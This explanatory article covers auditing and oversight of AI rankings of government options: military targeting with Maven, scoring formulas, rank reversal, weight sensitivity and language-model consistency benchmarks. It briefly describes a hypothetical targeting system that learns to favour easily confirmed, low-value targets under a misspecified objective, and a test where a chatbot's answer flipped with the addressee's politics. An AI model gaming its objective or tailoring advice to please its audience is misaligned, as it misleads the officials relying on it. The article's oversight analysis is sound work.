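# Auditing and oversight of AI-generated rankings of policy options in government

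## What is an AI-generated option ranking, and where do governments use one?

An AI-generated option ranking is a list of possible government actions that a computer system has ordered from best to worst for someone who has to choose among them, such as a minister, civil servant, emergency manager or military commander. The list may give scores or only the order. Governments ranked their options on paper and in committee long before computers, but software now produces part of the order, sometimes within seconds. That software increasingly contains a language model, which is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that is trained on text and answers written instructions (prompts).

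In an invented example, a river is rising above a town, and the regional governor has four options. She can evacuate tonight, raise the levee with sandbags, open a gate upstream and flood farmland instead, or wait twelve hours for a better forecast. Her criteria for judging them might be lives at risk, cost, and how easily she could reverse the step if the forecast changed. The weight of a criterion is how much it counts in the total. A governor who puts a heavy weight on reversibility will tend to wait, and one who cares almost only about lives will tend to evacuate, even if both believe the same things about the river.

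The term "ranking tool" covers the model, data, instructions, scoring rule and display that together produce the list, because a fault in any of them can change the order. For example, a good model can rank the governor's options badly if its map of the levees is out of date.

An audit is a structured examination of a tool against stated criteria by someone who did not build it, and it ends with a finding. Oversight is the standing power and duty of people or bodies to question, correct or stop the tool's use. An agency can have one without the other, but even a careful audit changes very little if the person who receives it has no power to stop the tool's use.

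### Four ways to get an order

The most direct way to get a ranking is to paste the governor's four options into a language model and ask it to order them from best to worst. The model usually gives reasons for its order, but it may not have scored the options. The reasons are also text it generated, so a reader can't treat them as a record of how it reached the ranking. Unless the prompt names the criteria and weights, the reader can't see what the model used in their place.

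A program can also show the model two options at a time and ask only which is better. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four options and 45 for ten. The program then combines the answers into one ranking by counting wins or applying some other rule. The answers can form a cycle, with evacuation beating sandbags, sandbags beating the gate and the gate beating evacuation. The order then depends on how a programmer chose to resolve the cycle.

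When options are scored on criteria, a model, an analyst or a database gives each option separate marks for lives, cost and reversibility. A formula called an aggregation rule then combines the marks into one ranking. The next section explains these formulas. If the tool displays its weights, this arrangement is the easiest to challenge, because the governor can point to a specific number and say it is wrong.

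Simulations and optimisers work from predicted outcomes. A simulation estimates what would happen under each option, such as how deep floodwater would be in each street by morning, and the computer sorts the options by the result. An optimiser searches many combinations of measures, such as placing sandbags and partly opening a floodgate, for the one that does best on a stated objective. These methods are more neutral than asking a chatbot in one respect, since a hydrologist can check the water levels, but someone still has to choose the objective. Sorting by the number of flooded homes and sorting by the monetary value of the damage can give different rankings, because some streets have more expensive houses.

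### From the question to the page

Real tools can mix these methods, and the mixture makes it hard to see who decided what. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, walk through an invented military case that is useful for this. Their subject is software that processes large volumes of data and produces recommendations for commanders, among them ranked courses of action. (A course of action is the military term for one worked-out option in a plan.)

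The case begins when intelligence analysts ask the system to identify and prioritise targets in an area of operations. A commander has usually chosen the aim and the area, and the analysts choose the wording of the request. The vendor and the military's own developers have already settled much of what "priority" will mean by picking the model, the data feeds and the behaviour to reward in training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how the system may learn to rank easily confirmed, low-value targets above high-value ones, which nobody involved wanted, if overseers reward an objective that differs slightly from the intended one.

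The software then combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, and displays a ranked list of targets. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. Whoever designed the display chose those columns. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available platforms with munitions to minimise the risk to civilians and friendly forces. Somebody must have decided how to weigh those two risks against each other, since the safest plan for civilians may not be the safest for the pilots. The memo's example does not identify who made that decision, which an auditor of a real system would want to know.

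Then the target prepares to move. The analyst queries the system again and limits the options to assets already on station. The new course of action uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the display shows a revised estimate of the harm. The authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians. They make the final choice, but only among the options that remain after the data, the developers' objective and the analyst's filter have narrowed the list.

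Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the US targeting process in six steps, following an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander requests options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on consequences, a planning directorate turns the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues the orders. A particular office is responsible for each choice. Software that combines several of these steps presumably saves time partly by removing handovers, which are also points where one office looks at another's work.

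### What the US military uses

The most prominent and most contested deployed case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir makes for the US military. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces it to a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to sort drone footage. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. US forces relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 by September, and had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

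The narrower claim that Maven ranked those targets has thinner support. It comes largely from *The Washington Post*, whose reporting other outlets carried, so its appearance in many places does not amount to many independent confirmations. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two unnamed people familiar with the process told the *Post* that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude built in, generated hundreds of possible targets during preparations for the strikes, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) carries a related line from the *Post*, in which three unnamed people refer to "target prioritisation". Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, but he does not say how he knows.

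Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a slightly different account publicly at a Palantir conference in March. He said that Maven identifies the friendly unit best positioned to strike a given target and generates courses of action for it, as Klare reports. Finding the best-positioned unit implies comparing units, so this official account implies some ordering of options. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarizes a report in *The Guardian* that the system also recommends weapons, taking into account stockpiles and past performance against similar targets.

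Accounts of the language model's role conflict. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface, added to a system that already worked, which helps to synchronise the other modules but does not itself recommend targets. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a former naval intelligence officer who is now a scholar of international relations gives Claude a larger role, saying that Maven's algorithms pick out potential targets and Claude helps planners "sort the information and decide on targets and priorities". Both accounts can be true if officers used the interface to ask which targets to prioritise. No public document establishes how often they did so.

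The model used in Maven also changed, or at least a second one was added. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from further use of Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. In June, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reported a court statement in which Stanley credited a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping to deliver over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the campaign's first four days. Stanley did not explain how operators used it. He listed Maven's missions as including targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment, so its 100,000 users may not all be looking at ranked targets. The Maven name covered models from at least two companies within a single campaign, which makes auditing harder because testing one model reveals little about the other.

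Other military examples are further from daily use. NDTV, citing a *WIRED* report, described Palantir demonstrations in which a chatbot helps analysts review intelligence and generate possible battlefield plans. These demonstrations show only what Palantir offers. The US Air Force has run experiments with machine-generated courses of action, which a later section discusses.

### Outside the military, mostly searching and summarising

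Intelligence agencies use some of the same software. Palantir said in November 2024 that Claude would be added to products that US intelligence and defence agencies use, to help analysts find patterns in large datasets and to support decisions during operations. Finding patterns is a search task. Its results can be used in a ranking, as those from the intelligence database are in the targeting process, but the search itself does not rank options. There is little public evidence that AI is used to rank competing intelligence assessments.

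The documented case in emergency management is similar. The US Department of Energy has used a tool from Dataminr since January 2025 to provide information about incidents around nuclear security sites and other locations, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. The department's inventory describes the tool as a substitute for a large team, but nothing in the description indicates that it tells emergency managers which response is best.

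Civilian policy offices mostly use AI to read and draft. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the campaigning non-profit AlgorithmWatch, reports that officials in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom use chatbots to do research, summarise documents and generate ideas. The British government's in-house tool, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down as commercial products took over. Most of what officials type into these tools is secret. The British technology secretary's released prompts were seven simple questions, including one about which podcasts to appear on. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot, asking it to structure his thoughts and add two or three ideas. His ministry, however, said in response to a freedom of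 information request that he had not used one in his capacity as minister.

Officials can get a ranking from a language model without asking for one. AlgorithmWatch tested language models with the kind of prompt that officials might write, asking which policy position the evidence "most strongly supports". An answer to that question puts one position first without showing the reader how the others ranked. In one case, changing the addressee from a centre-left politician to a centre-right one reversed the answer. The tests were small, and other prompts showed no such effect.

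Policy evaluation, the study of whether past policies worked, comes somewhat closer to ranking options. The OECD's *Policy evaluation* describes the use of AI in this field as limited and mostly experimental. Norway's audit office used machine learning to classify over 300,000 police cases, and the European Commission has a tool that summarises policy documents across the EU's languages. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its members on policy, used AI to assess more than 1,500 environmental policies in 41 countries and identified the combinations that reduced emissions. A minister could easily turn such a result into a ranking of options, though it concerns what worked elsewhere.

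The OECD decided against ranking policies in a tool that helps governments find examples of other countries' AI policies. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes the tool, which is now in a pilot release. The tool presents examples without grading, ranking or endorsing them, partly because the OECD does not vet submissions for effectiveness. Its designers also dropped numerical answer scales in case these suggested a scoring system. The tool still orders some of its output. Its questionnaire produces a prioritised list of policy areas that need action, and its search component sorts documents by relevance, so a user could mistake the top result for the best policy.

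The most complete civilian ranking of options, described in RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), is still a proposal, and no county in the article has built it. In its hypothetical example, a policymaker is considering low-income housing on the east side of a county. AI compares housing, health and environmental plans, finds that the area also needs transitional housing and flood protection, and suggests further sites across the county. It then ranks its recommendations by how well they fit forecasts of climate risk and population growth and existing development plans. Residents see a public version and object that the estimate of need overlooks domestic workers, so the system adds sites for them.

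### The case for using them, and the worry about the list

Officials most often argue that AI saves time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, that AI tools turn processes that take hours or even days into seconds while humans keep the final decision. The study also describes a US Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A related argument is that AI can cover more information. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that the technology can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can, and Stanley promotes Maven as one screen that replaces eight or nine systems. RAND's housing case adds the argument that AI can help find overlooked options, because departments that plan housing, health and flood defences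 separately may never see the site that serves all three.

These are real advantages where delay leads to deaths. But the evidence for them consists of counts of staff, hours and targets, which don't show whether the top-ranked item belonged there. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that leaders in that war mistook speed and scale for victory, and that the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes bring strategic success. A ranked list of targets also leaves out the option of not striking at all, so someone has to raise it separately.

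The main objection is that AI can shape a decision before an official sees the options. Retired lieutenant general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the chain of decisions that leads to a strike and AI controlling it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this distinction gives false comfort, because a supporting system can "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander may then keep full formal control over a choice that the software has already narrowed. The disagreement is about whether the person making the final decision has enough time and independent information to reject the whole list. Feldstein describes the time operators had for review as exceedingly small.

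Critics often cite the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, and it supports part of their case. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other counts exceed 170. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and according to Defense One, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he calls AI's role unclear, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. An outdated record would have misled a human planner too, but the software may have sped up targeting and left less time for anyone to notice the error.

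CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A question such as what the enemy will do next carries uncertainty that no system can eliminate, even with better data. The governor's flood model has a firmer basis than any ranking of diplomatic responses, although the two lists could look equally precise.

Civil servants have always framed choices for ministers, and a human-written memo with three options also leaves others out. AlgorithmWatch concedes that bias and unclear influence were always risks in government, but its researchers worry more about repetition. If several officials put similar questions to similar chatbots, their agreement may look like consensus when it only reflects the same model. The advice may then reach a minister without anyone having weighed the trade-offs.

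## How do scores become an order, and what can change it?

Someone has to weigh the trade-offs between criteria before a tool can turn scores on them into one order. The tool starts from a table of scores, with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. An official can read a small table directly, but 13 options and 11 criteria make 143 cells, and most people will look only at the final order.

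In an invented example, three options have scores out of 10 on two criteria, and higher is better on both: A (9, 4), B (6, 8) and C (5, 2).

### Two formulas, two winners

The simplest aggregation rule is the weighted sum. Raw scores often come in different units, such as money and lives, so the tool first rescales each column, commonly by giving the worst option in it 0 and the best 1. It then multiplies each rescaled score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results. If $x_{ij}$ is the raw score of option $i$ on criterion $j$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, then

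$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \text{worst}_j}{\text{best}_j - \text{worst}_j}, \qquad S_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}.$$

On the first criterion, A gets 1, B gets 0.25 and C gets 0. On the second, A gets 0.333, B gets 1 and C gets 0. With equal weights, A totals 0.667 and B totals 0.625, so A comes first by a small margin.

TOPSIS (the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) is another common rule. It ranks options by how near they lie to an imaginary best option and how far they lie from an imaginary worst one. With the same scores and equal weights, the steps are:

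1. Normalise. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of squares in its column, $r_{ij} = x_{ij} / \sqrt{\sum_k x_{kj}^2}$. A's 9 becomes 9/11.92, or 0.755.
2. Multiply by the weights, $v_{ij} = w_j r_{ij}$. A is now at (0.378, 0.218), B at (0.252, 0.436) and C at (0.210, 0.109).
3. Find the best and worst points by taking the highest and lowest value in each column. The best point, $v^+$, is (0.378, 0.436), which no real option reaches. The worst, $v^-$, is (0.210, 0.109), which is where C lies.
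4. Measure each option's distance from both points, $d_i^{+} = \sqrt{\sum_j (v_{ij} - v_j^{+})^2}$ and likewise $d_i^{-}$. A is 0.218 from the best point and 0.200 from the worst. B is 0.126 from the best and 0.330 from the worst.
5. Compute the closeness, $c_i = d_i^{-} / (d_i^{+} + d_i^{-})$, which runs from 0 at the worst point to 1 at the best. A gets 0.478, B gets 0.724 and C gets 0.

So B wins comfortably under TOPSIS and loses narrowly under the weighted sum. The rescaling in step 1 is enough to explain the switch, because adding up the numbers from step 2 also puts B ahead, by 0.688 to 0.596. An official who sees only "equal weights" on the screen can't tell which calculation the tool used.

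Both rules let a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. If the governor in the flood example thinks no saving justifies more than a certain risk to life, she needs a cut-off that removes options above that limit before scoring starts.

### Thirteen climate policies, scored by GPT-4

A language model can fill in the table. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 score 13 climate policies that American cities and counties consider. They prompted the model separately for each cell, describing one policy and one criterion and asking for a rating from 1 to 10. Two of the 11 criteria concerned the climate, namely mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (coping with the effects of warming). The other nine concerned quality of life, such as health, convenience, aesthetics and access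 to shops and schools.

GPT-4 generated reasons along with its ratings. One answer described leaf blowers as a fairly minor source of emissions and rated a ban on petrol-powered ones at 4 to 5 for mitigation. Somebody then had to turn that range into a single number. The standard prompt didn't define the ends of the scale, and this answer included GPT-4's own definition, from negligible to transformative.

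Bina and colleagues ranked the policies with TOPSIS and gave all 11 criteria equal weight. Nine of the criteria were about quality of life, so even equal weights gave quality of life 82% of the total and the climate only 18%. The team also published results for each group of criteria alone, which makes the effect of the weighting easy to see. "Complete streets" in the table below are roads designed for walking, cycling and buses as well as cars.

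| Policy | GPT-4, all 11 criteria (of 13) | GPT-4, nine quality-of-life criteria (of 13) | GPT-4, two climate criteria (of 13) | Human exercise (of the 11 shared policies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete streets | 1 | 1 | 4 (tied) | 2 |
| Nature-based solutions | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Electrifying municipal vehicles | 7 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Plastic bag ban | 10 | 8 | 13 | not scored |
| Food rescue programmes | 12 | 13 | 10 | 5 |

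Electrifying municipal vehicles ranks seventh when all 11 criteria count and second when only the two climate criteria do, although GPT-4's scores are the same in both cases. A mayor who cares mainly about emissions and one who cares mainly about street life would get quite different advice from this table, and both could truthfully claim to be following the AI.

The last column comes from an exercise in which members of the team's own lab scored 21 policies, 11 of which were also on GPT-4's list. Electrifying municipal vehicles came 10th of those 11. The same four policies lead both rankings, in almost the same order. Bina and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's results roughly match those of the human exercise and that, after modest checking, its scores can serve as a starting point for deliberation.

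But nearly all the agreement is among the top four policies. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Calculated from the two published orders, the correlation is 0.74 for all 11 shared policies and zero for the seven below the top four. Food rescue programmes, which pass surplus food to people who need it, rank fifth of the 11 in the human order and 10th in GPT-4's. Seven policies are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result gives no reason to rely on GPT-4's order below the top four.

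The human order can't be treated as the correct one either. The scorers were mostly students, with a few faculty members. They used only the nine quality-of-life criteria, which would push a policy like electrifying vehicles down the list. On their 0-to-5 scale, a 0 could mean that a policy was irrelevant to quality of life or that it did harm. The different criteria don't explain the poor match among the seven lower policies, though. The correlation there is still zero when the two climate criteria are left out of GPT-4's ranking.

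The lab's final order also combined nine decision rules, and one of them looks faulty. The Hurwicz rule is supposed to blend an option's best and worst scores, but its published results follow the gap between them. Resilience hubs (neighbourhood centres for use in emergencies), which scored from 0 to 5, tie for first place under this rule, while complete streets, which scored from 3 to 5, tie for last. Leaving the rule out makes energy efficiency programmes and residential electric cooking swap places in the combined order. An auditor who looked only at the AI's scores would have missed this apparent fault, because no language model was involved in it.

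GPT-4 dates from 2023, and several generations of models have replaced it, so the study is weak evidence about the scores a current model would give. The weights, however, would affect the order with any scorer. The next section covers how consistent such scores are and whether they lean in one direction.

### When a hopeless option changes the winner

Suppose that somebody adds a fourth option, D (1, 2), to the invented table. D is no better than any rival on either criterion, and nobody would choose it. Yet under the weighted sum it changes the winner:

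| Option | Total before D | Total after D |
|---|---|---|
| A (9, 4) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| B (6, 8) | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| C (5, 2) | 0 | 0.25 |
| D (1, 2) | – | 0 |

This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third. Adding D widens the range of scores on the first criterion from 5–9 to 1–9, so each raw point counts for half as much after rescaling. A's three-point advantage over B on that criterion shrinks from 0.375 to 0.1875 in the total, while B's four-point advantage on the second stays at 0.333. If the first criterion measured lives protected and the second measured money saved, adding D would have halved the value of a life relative to money, even though the weights on the screen would still be 50% and 50%.

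TOPSIS keeps B ahead in this case, although A's closeness rises from 0.478 to 0.622. It can also produce reversals, because its best and worst points depend on which options are on the list.

Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, rebuilt 27 worked examples from 20 published ranking methods and ran three tests on each. When they made the losing options worse, one at a time, the winner stayed first in 26 of the 27 examples (96.3%). They then ranked every pair of options separately and found cycles like the one in the flood example in four examples (14.8%). When they tried to rebuild the full order from the pairs, the result differed from the original in 13 examples (48.1%).

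None of these tests only adds an option, so none of the percentages measures how often a new option like D would change the winner. The rebuilding test is the closest, because it compares how two options rank on their own with how they rank alongside others. For an official who cares only about first place, the 96.3% is more relevant and fairly reassuring, but that test is mild because it uses the gaps between neighbouring options to limit how much worse each losing option becomes. The original authors also picked the examples to show off their methods, and nobody has done the same count for rankings in government use.

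Specialists disagree about whether a reversal is an error. According to Cabral and colleagues, one side treats reversals as irregularities that a reliable method should not produce. The other side replies that there is no true ranking to find, so instability need not discredit the method. Thomas Saaty, who developed a widely used method based on pairwise comparisons, and Luis Vargas argued that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. Their argument is persuasive when the new option provides information. For example, a cheap new flood barrier might show the governor that her other options are overpriced. D provides no such information, and it is hard to see how she could defend changing her mind because of it.

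Fixed scales prevent this kind of reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) traces many reversals to rescaling against the full set of options and lists fixed reference values among the remedies. If both criteria always run from 0 to 10, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.70, with or without D. Whoever sets the ends of the scale still decides how much one criterion is worth in terms of the other, but can do so before anyone knows which options will be on the list.

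Turning verbal judgements into numbers can cause a different kind of reversal. In a NASA example that Mazurek and Calvo examine, astronauts compared 20 possible capabilities of a planned lunar station, two at a time, and marked the more important one. NASA's manual counted each preference as a ratio of 2 to 1, a choice that Mazurek and Calvo call arbitrary. They took six of the capabilities and tried ratios from 2 to 7. Trash removal ranked above a room table at ratios of 2 and 3, but below it from 4 upwards, though the astronauts' answers were the same. The two were almost level, so the reversal mattered little here. Another formula, based on the geometric mean of each capability's comparisons, leaves them tied at every ratio. A tool that asks a language model which of two options is better, and then converts the answers into ratios, also depends on a choice of ratio.

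### How far the weights can move

For a weighted sum, an auditor can calculate exactly how much the weights must change before two options swap. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, start from the condition for one option to outrank another, which is that the weighted differences between their scores add up to more than zero. Let $d_j$ be A's rescaled score minus B's on criterion $j$. A's lead is then

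$$L = \sum_j w_j d_j.$$

Moving an amount of weight $\delta$ from criterion $p$ to criterion $q$ changes the lead to $L - \delta(d_p - d_q)$. The lead disappears when $\delta = L / (d_p - d_q)$. To make that shift as small as possible, take weight from the criterion where A does best against B and give it to the one where A does worst:

$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{L}{\max_j d_j - \min_j d_j}.$$

This holds as long as the first of those criteria has at least that much weight. If it has less, the auditor has to take weight from other criteria as well. If A is at least as good as B on every criterion, no change of weights can put B ahead.

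In the invented case, before D arrives, A leads by 0.042 and the differences are 0.75 and −0.667. The smallest shift in weight that produces a tie is therefore 0.042/1.417, or about 0.03. That gives weights of 47% and 53%, and hardly anyone could justify choosing 50% over 47%. The order is more stable in Chen and Jagadish's example with job candidates. The leading candidate scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, and the runner-up scores 99 and 89. With weights of 60% and 40%, the leader is ahead by 96.2 to 95. By the same formula, the two tie only if 15 percentage points of weight move to aptitude. TOPSIS has no equally short formula, because its distances involve squares, but a computer can recalculate the order with many different weights.

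The smallest shift concerns one pair of options. Another useful measure is the share of plausible weightings under which an option comes first. A computer can estimate this share by drawing thousands of sets of weights from the range that people consider reasonable, ranking the options with each set and counting how often each option comes first. With two criteria, the share can be calculated directly from the tie point. If every split from 0/100 to 100/0 is equally likely, the leading job candidate comes first under 75% of weightings, while the full order of all three candidates stays the same under only 50%. Chen and Jagadish draw weights from a slightly different distribution, which would make these shares about 80% and 59%, so an auditor should report how the weights were drawn.

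If the scales depend on which options are listed, a stability figure can be as fragile as the ranking it describes. In the invented case, suppose everyone agrees that the first criterion should get between 40% and 60% of the weight. A then wins under about 65% of those weightings before D is added to the list, and under none of them afterwards.

An official also needs to know which part of the order is stable. Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 universities on eight attributes and then drew two million sets of weights. Only ten sets reproduced the full order, but the same five universities filled the top five places in 69% of the draws. That second figure is the relevant kind for a minister who will fund the best five options, but a minister who will pick only one needs to know how often the same option comes first.

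Chen and Jagadish warn that a stable ranking isn't necessarily the most appropriate one. If GPT-4 overrates a policy on every criterion, it may rank first under every weighting and still be a poor choice.

### Weights are political choices

The share of plausible weightings depends on who decides which ones are plausible. A weight sets how much of one good a government will give up for another, and data about floods or emissions can't determine how much that should be.

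Experts often choose the weights. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (Abdussami, Daley and colleagues, 2026) ranks 85 retired American coal plants as possible sites for fusion power stations, using 21 criteria. Five fusion experts, three of whom worked for private organisations, supplied the judgements behind the weights. The most important factors were federal incentives, transport, substations and energy prices. The experts may well be right about what a fusion developer needs, but people who live near the sites might have put more weight on hazards.

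A tool can instead leave the weights for the user to set. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built a method that searches for the best package of measures against harms from generative AI in the news media, such as political manipulation. It selects packages and doesn't put single measures in order, but it has to score the packages to compare them. The score is

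$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D,$$

where $M$ is the simulated reduction in harm, $C$ is the cost, $D$ is public support, and the Greek letters are the weights.

To estimate $M$, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the package were in force. A model then rates how severe and widespread the harm seems in each version, using prompts tuned to bring its ratings close to those of members of the public. The researchers rated the cost of each measure, and crowdworkers had rated how much they agreed with it and how urgent it was. A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring packages by repeatedly combining and slightly altering good ones. The table gives averages over three kinds of harm, and its last column shows the fall in severity on a five-point scale.

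| Weights (harm / cost / public) | Measures chosen | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

A minister who chose equal weights would get a package of one or two measures, while a minister who considered only harm would get about 11. When cost had no weight, 67% of the runs included at least one measure that the researchers had judged legally or technically impossible.

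The order depends on how the formula combines scores as well as on the weights. The formula adds up the costs of the measures in a package but averages their public support. Each extra measure therefore makes a package look more expensive, but its support isn't added to a total. Averaging both would have favoured larger packages. A minister who could adjust only the three weights would probably never learn that the formula treats cost and support differently.

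The falls in severity are also weaker evidence than they look, because they are a model's estimate of how crowdworkers would react to stories. Barnett and colleagues state that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm. Human raters in the first set of data hardly agreed with one another (an average reliability of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the team collected a larger set for testing. On that set, the model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at between 0.62 and 0.79. Repeated runs with the same weights often produced different packages, and no policymaker has yet tried the method. It does demonstrate well how strongly its results depend on the weights.

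Barnett and colleagues defend setting the weights in advance because it makes the user's priorities explicit. The main alternative is to find the packages that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another, and let the user choose among them. Fixing the weights first makes it harder for a minister to adjust them until her favourite wins. But few people know what a weight of 25% on cost means until they see how it affects the ranking, and a minister may reasonably want to change it then. A record of every set of weights she tried would let her learn from the results and let others see whether she adjusted the weights to get a particular answer.

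### The option with no row

These tests cover only the options already in the table. If nobody has listed the best course of action, changing the weights can't add it, and the listed options' shares of first places will still add up to 100%.

In the Pennsylvania study's human exercise, for example, routes for walking and cycling came third of 21 policies, public transit fifth, development around transit stops sixth and shade trees seventh. GPT-4 scored none of these four. It scored 13 policies that the team had picked from a database of more than 120 because they seemed promising. GPT-4 might have scored public transit badly, but a council that received only its ranking would not know that anyone had considered transit.

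Even a very large search can miss options that nobody suggested. Barnett and colleagues' 31 measures against political manipulation make over two billion possible packages, but none contains a measure that crowdworkers didn't suggest. Suggested options can also drop out. Any one of the researchers could rule out a measure as impossible, which left 22 of the 31 whenever cost was considered. They ruled out having social media companies label AI-generated posts, for example, on the ground that nobody can yet identify all such posts. A minister might well object that partial labelling is better than none.

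Filters inside ranking software have a similar effect. Cabral and colleagues describe common filters that discard any option that misses a minimum standard or that another option beats outright. The governor's cut-off for risk to life would be one such filter. These filters can be sensible, but the official should see what they removed and why. Cabral and colleagues' software can put the discarded options back in last place, so the official can at least still see them.

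Finding an option missing from the list requires people who know the problem and haven't yet seen the ranking. They can write down their own options, including doing nothing, and compare them with the tool's list. Any full audit should include this step. If they find a missing option, somebody has to add a row for it and run the ranking again. In a weighted sum with fixed scales, the existing options keep their totals. If the scales are set from the listed options, the new row may also reorder the existing options, as D did.

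## How steady and impartial are a language model's judgements of options?

When a language model fills in the table of scores, running it a second time can change the winner. In the invented table of three options, A beat B by 0.667 to 0.625. Suppose a second run gives B a 7 on the first criterion instead of a 6. B's total rises to 0.75 and it comes first, although the options, weights and formula are unchanged. An official who relies on such a tool needs to know how much the model's judgements vary between runs. A model that gives the same answer every time can still be biased.

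### Asking the same question again

A language model generates its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a guide for policymakers, explains that this is why the same input won't necessarily produce the same output. If the probabilities in the flood case are 55% for "evacuate" and 45% for "sandbags", two officials who ask the same question will get different answers about half the time.

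A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely one. The tool would then answer "evacuate" on every run, which looks steadier, but the governor could not tell that sandbags had almost tied.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI measured this variation on policy questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios for the benchmark (a standard set of test questions), 76 of them about how far a state should escalate in a crisis. In those 76, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The team varied the state and the wording to make 9,514 prompts,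 and put each one to eight models five times at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Crisis prompts where all five answers match | Crisis prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Arms control prompts where all five answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 86% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 63% |
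| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 57% |
| All models | 43% | 24% | 65% |

A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time, which most people would call fairly steady, would produce five matching answers on only 44% of prompts, close to the 43% observed. But it would also produce at least four matching answers on about 84% of prompts, and the actual share was 67%. The answers to some of the crisis prompts must therefore have been split much more evenly than 85 to 15.

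Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring options, such as threatening conventional force and using it, but on 11% of crisis prompts the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. The runs agreed 99% of the time on whether a state should build nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. A test on easy questions will therefore make a model look steadier than it is on contested ones, where officials are more likely to want advice.

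### First on the list, or last

The order in which a prompt lists the options can affect the model's answer. Researchers test for this by shuffling the options and counting how often the model picks each position. If position has no effect, the model should pick each of five positions 20% of the time.

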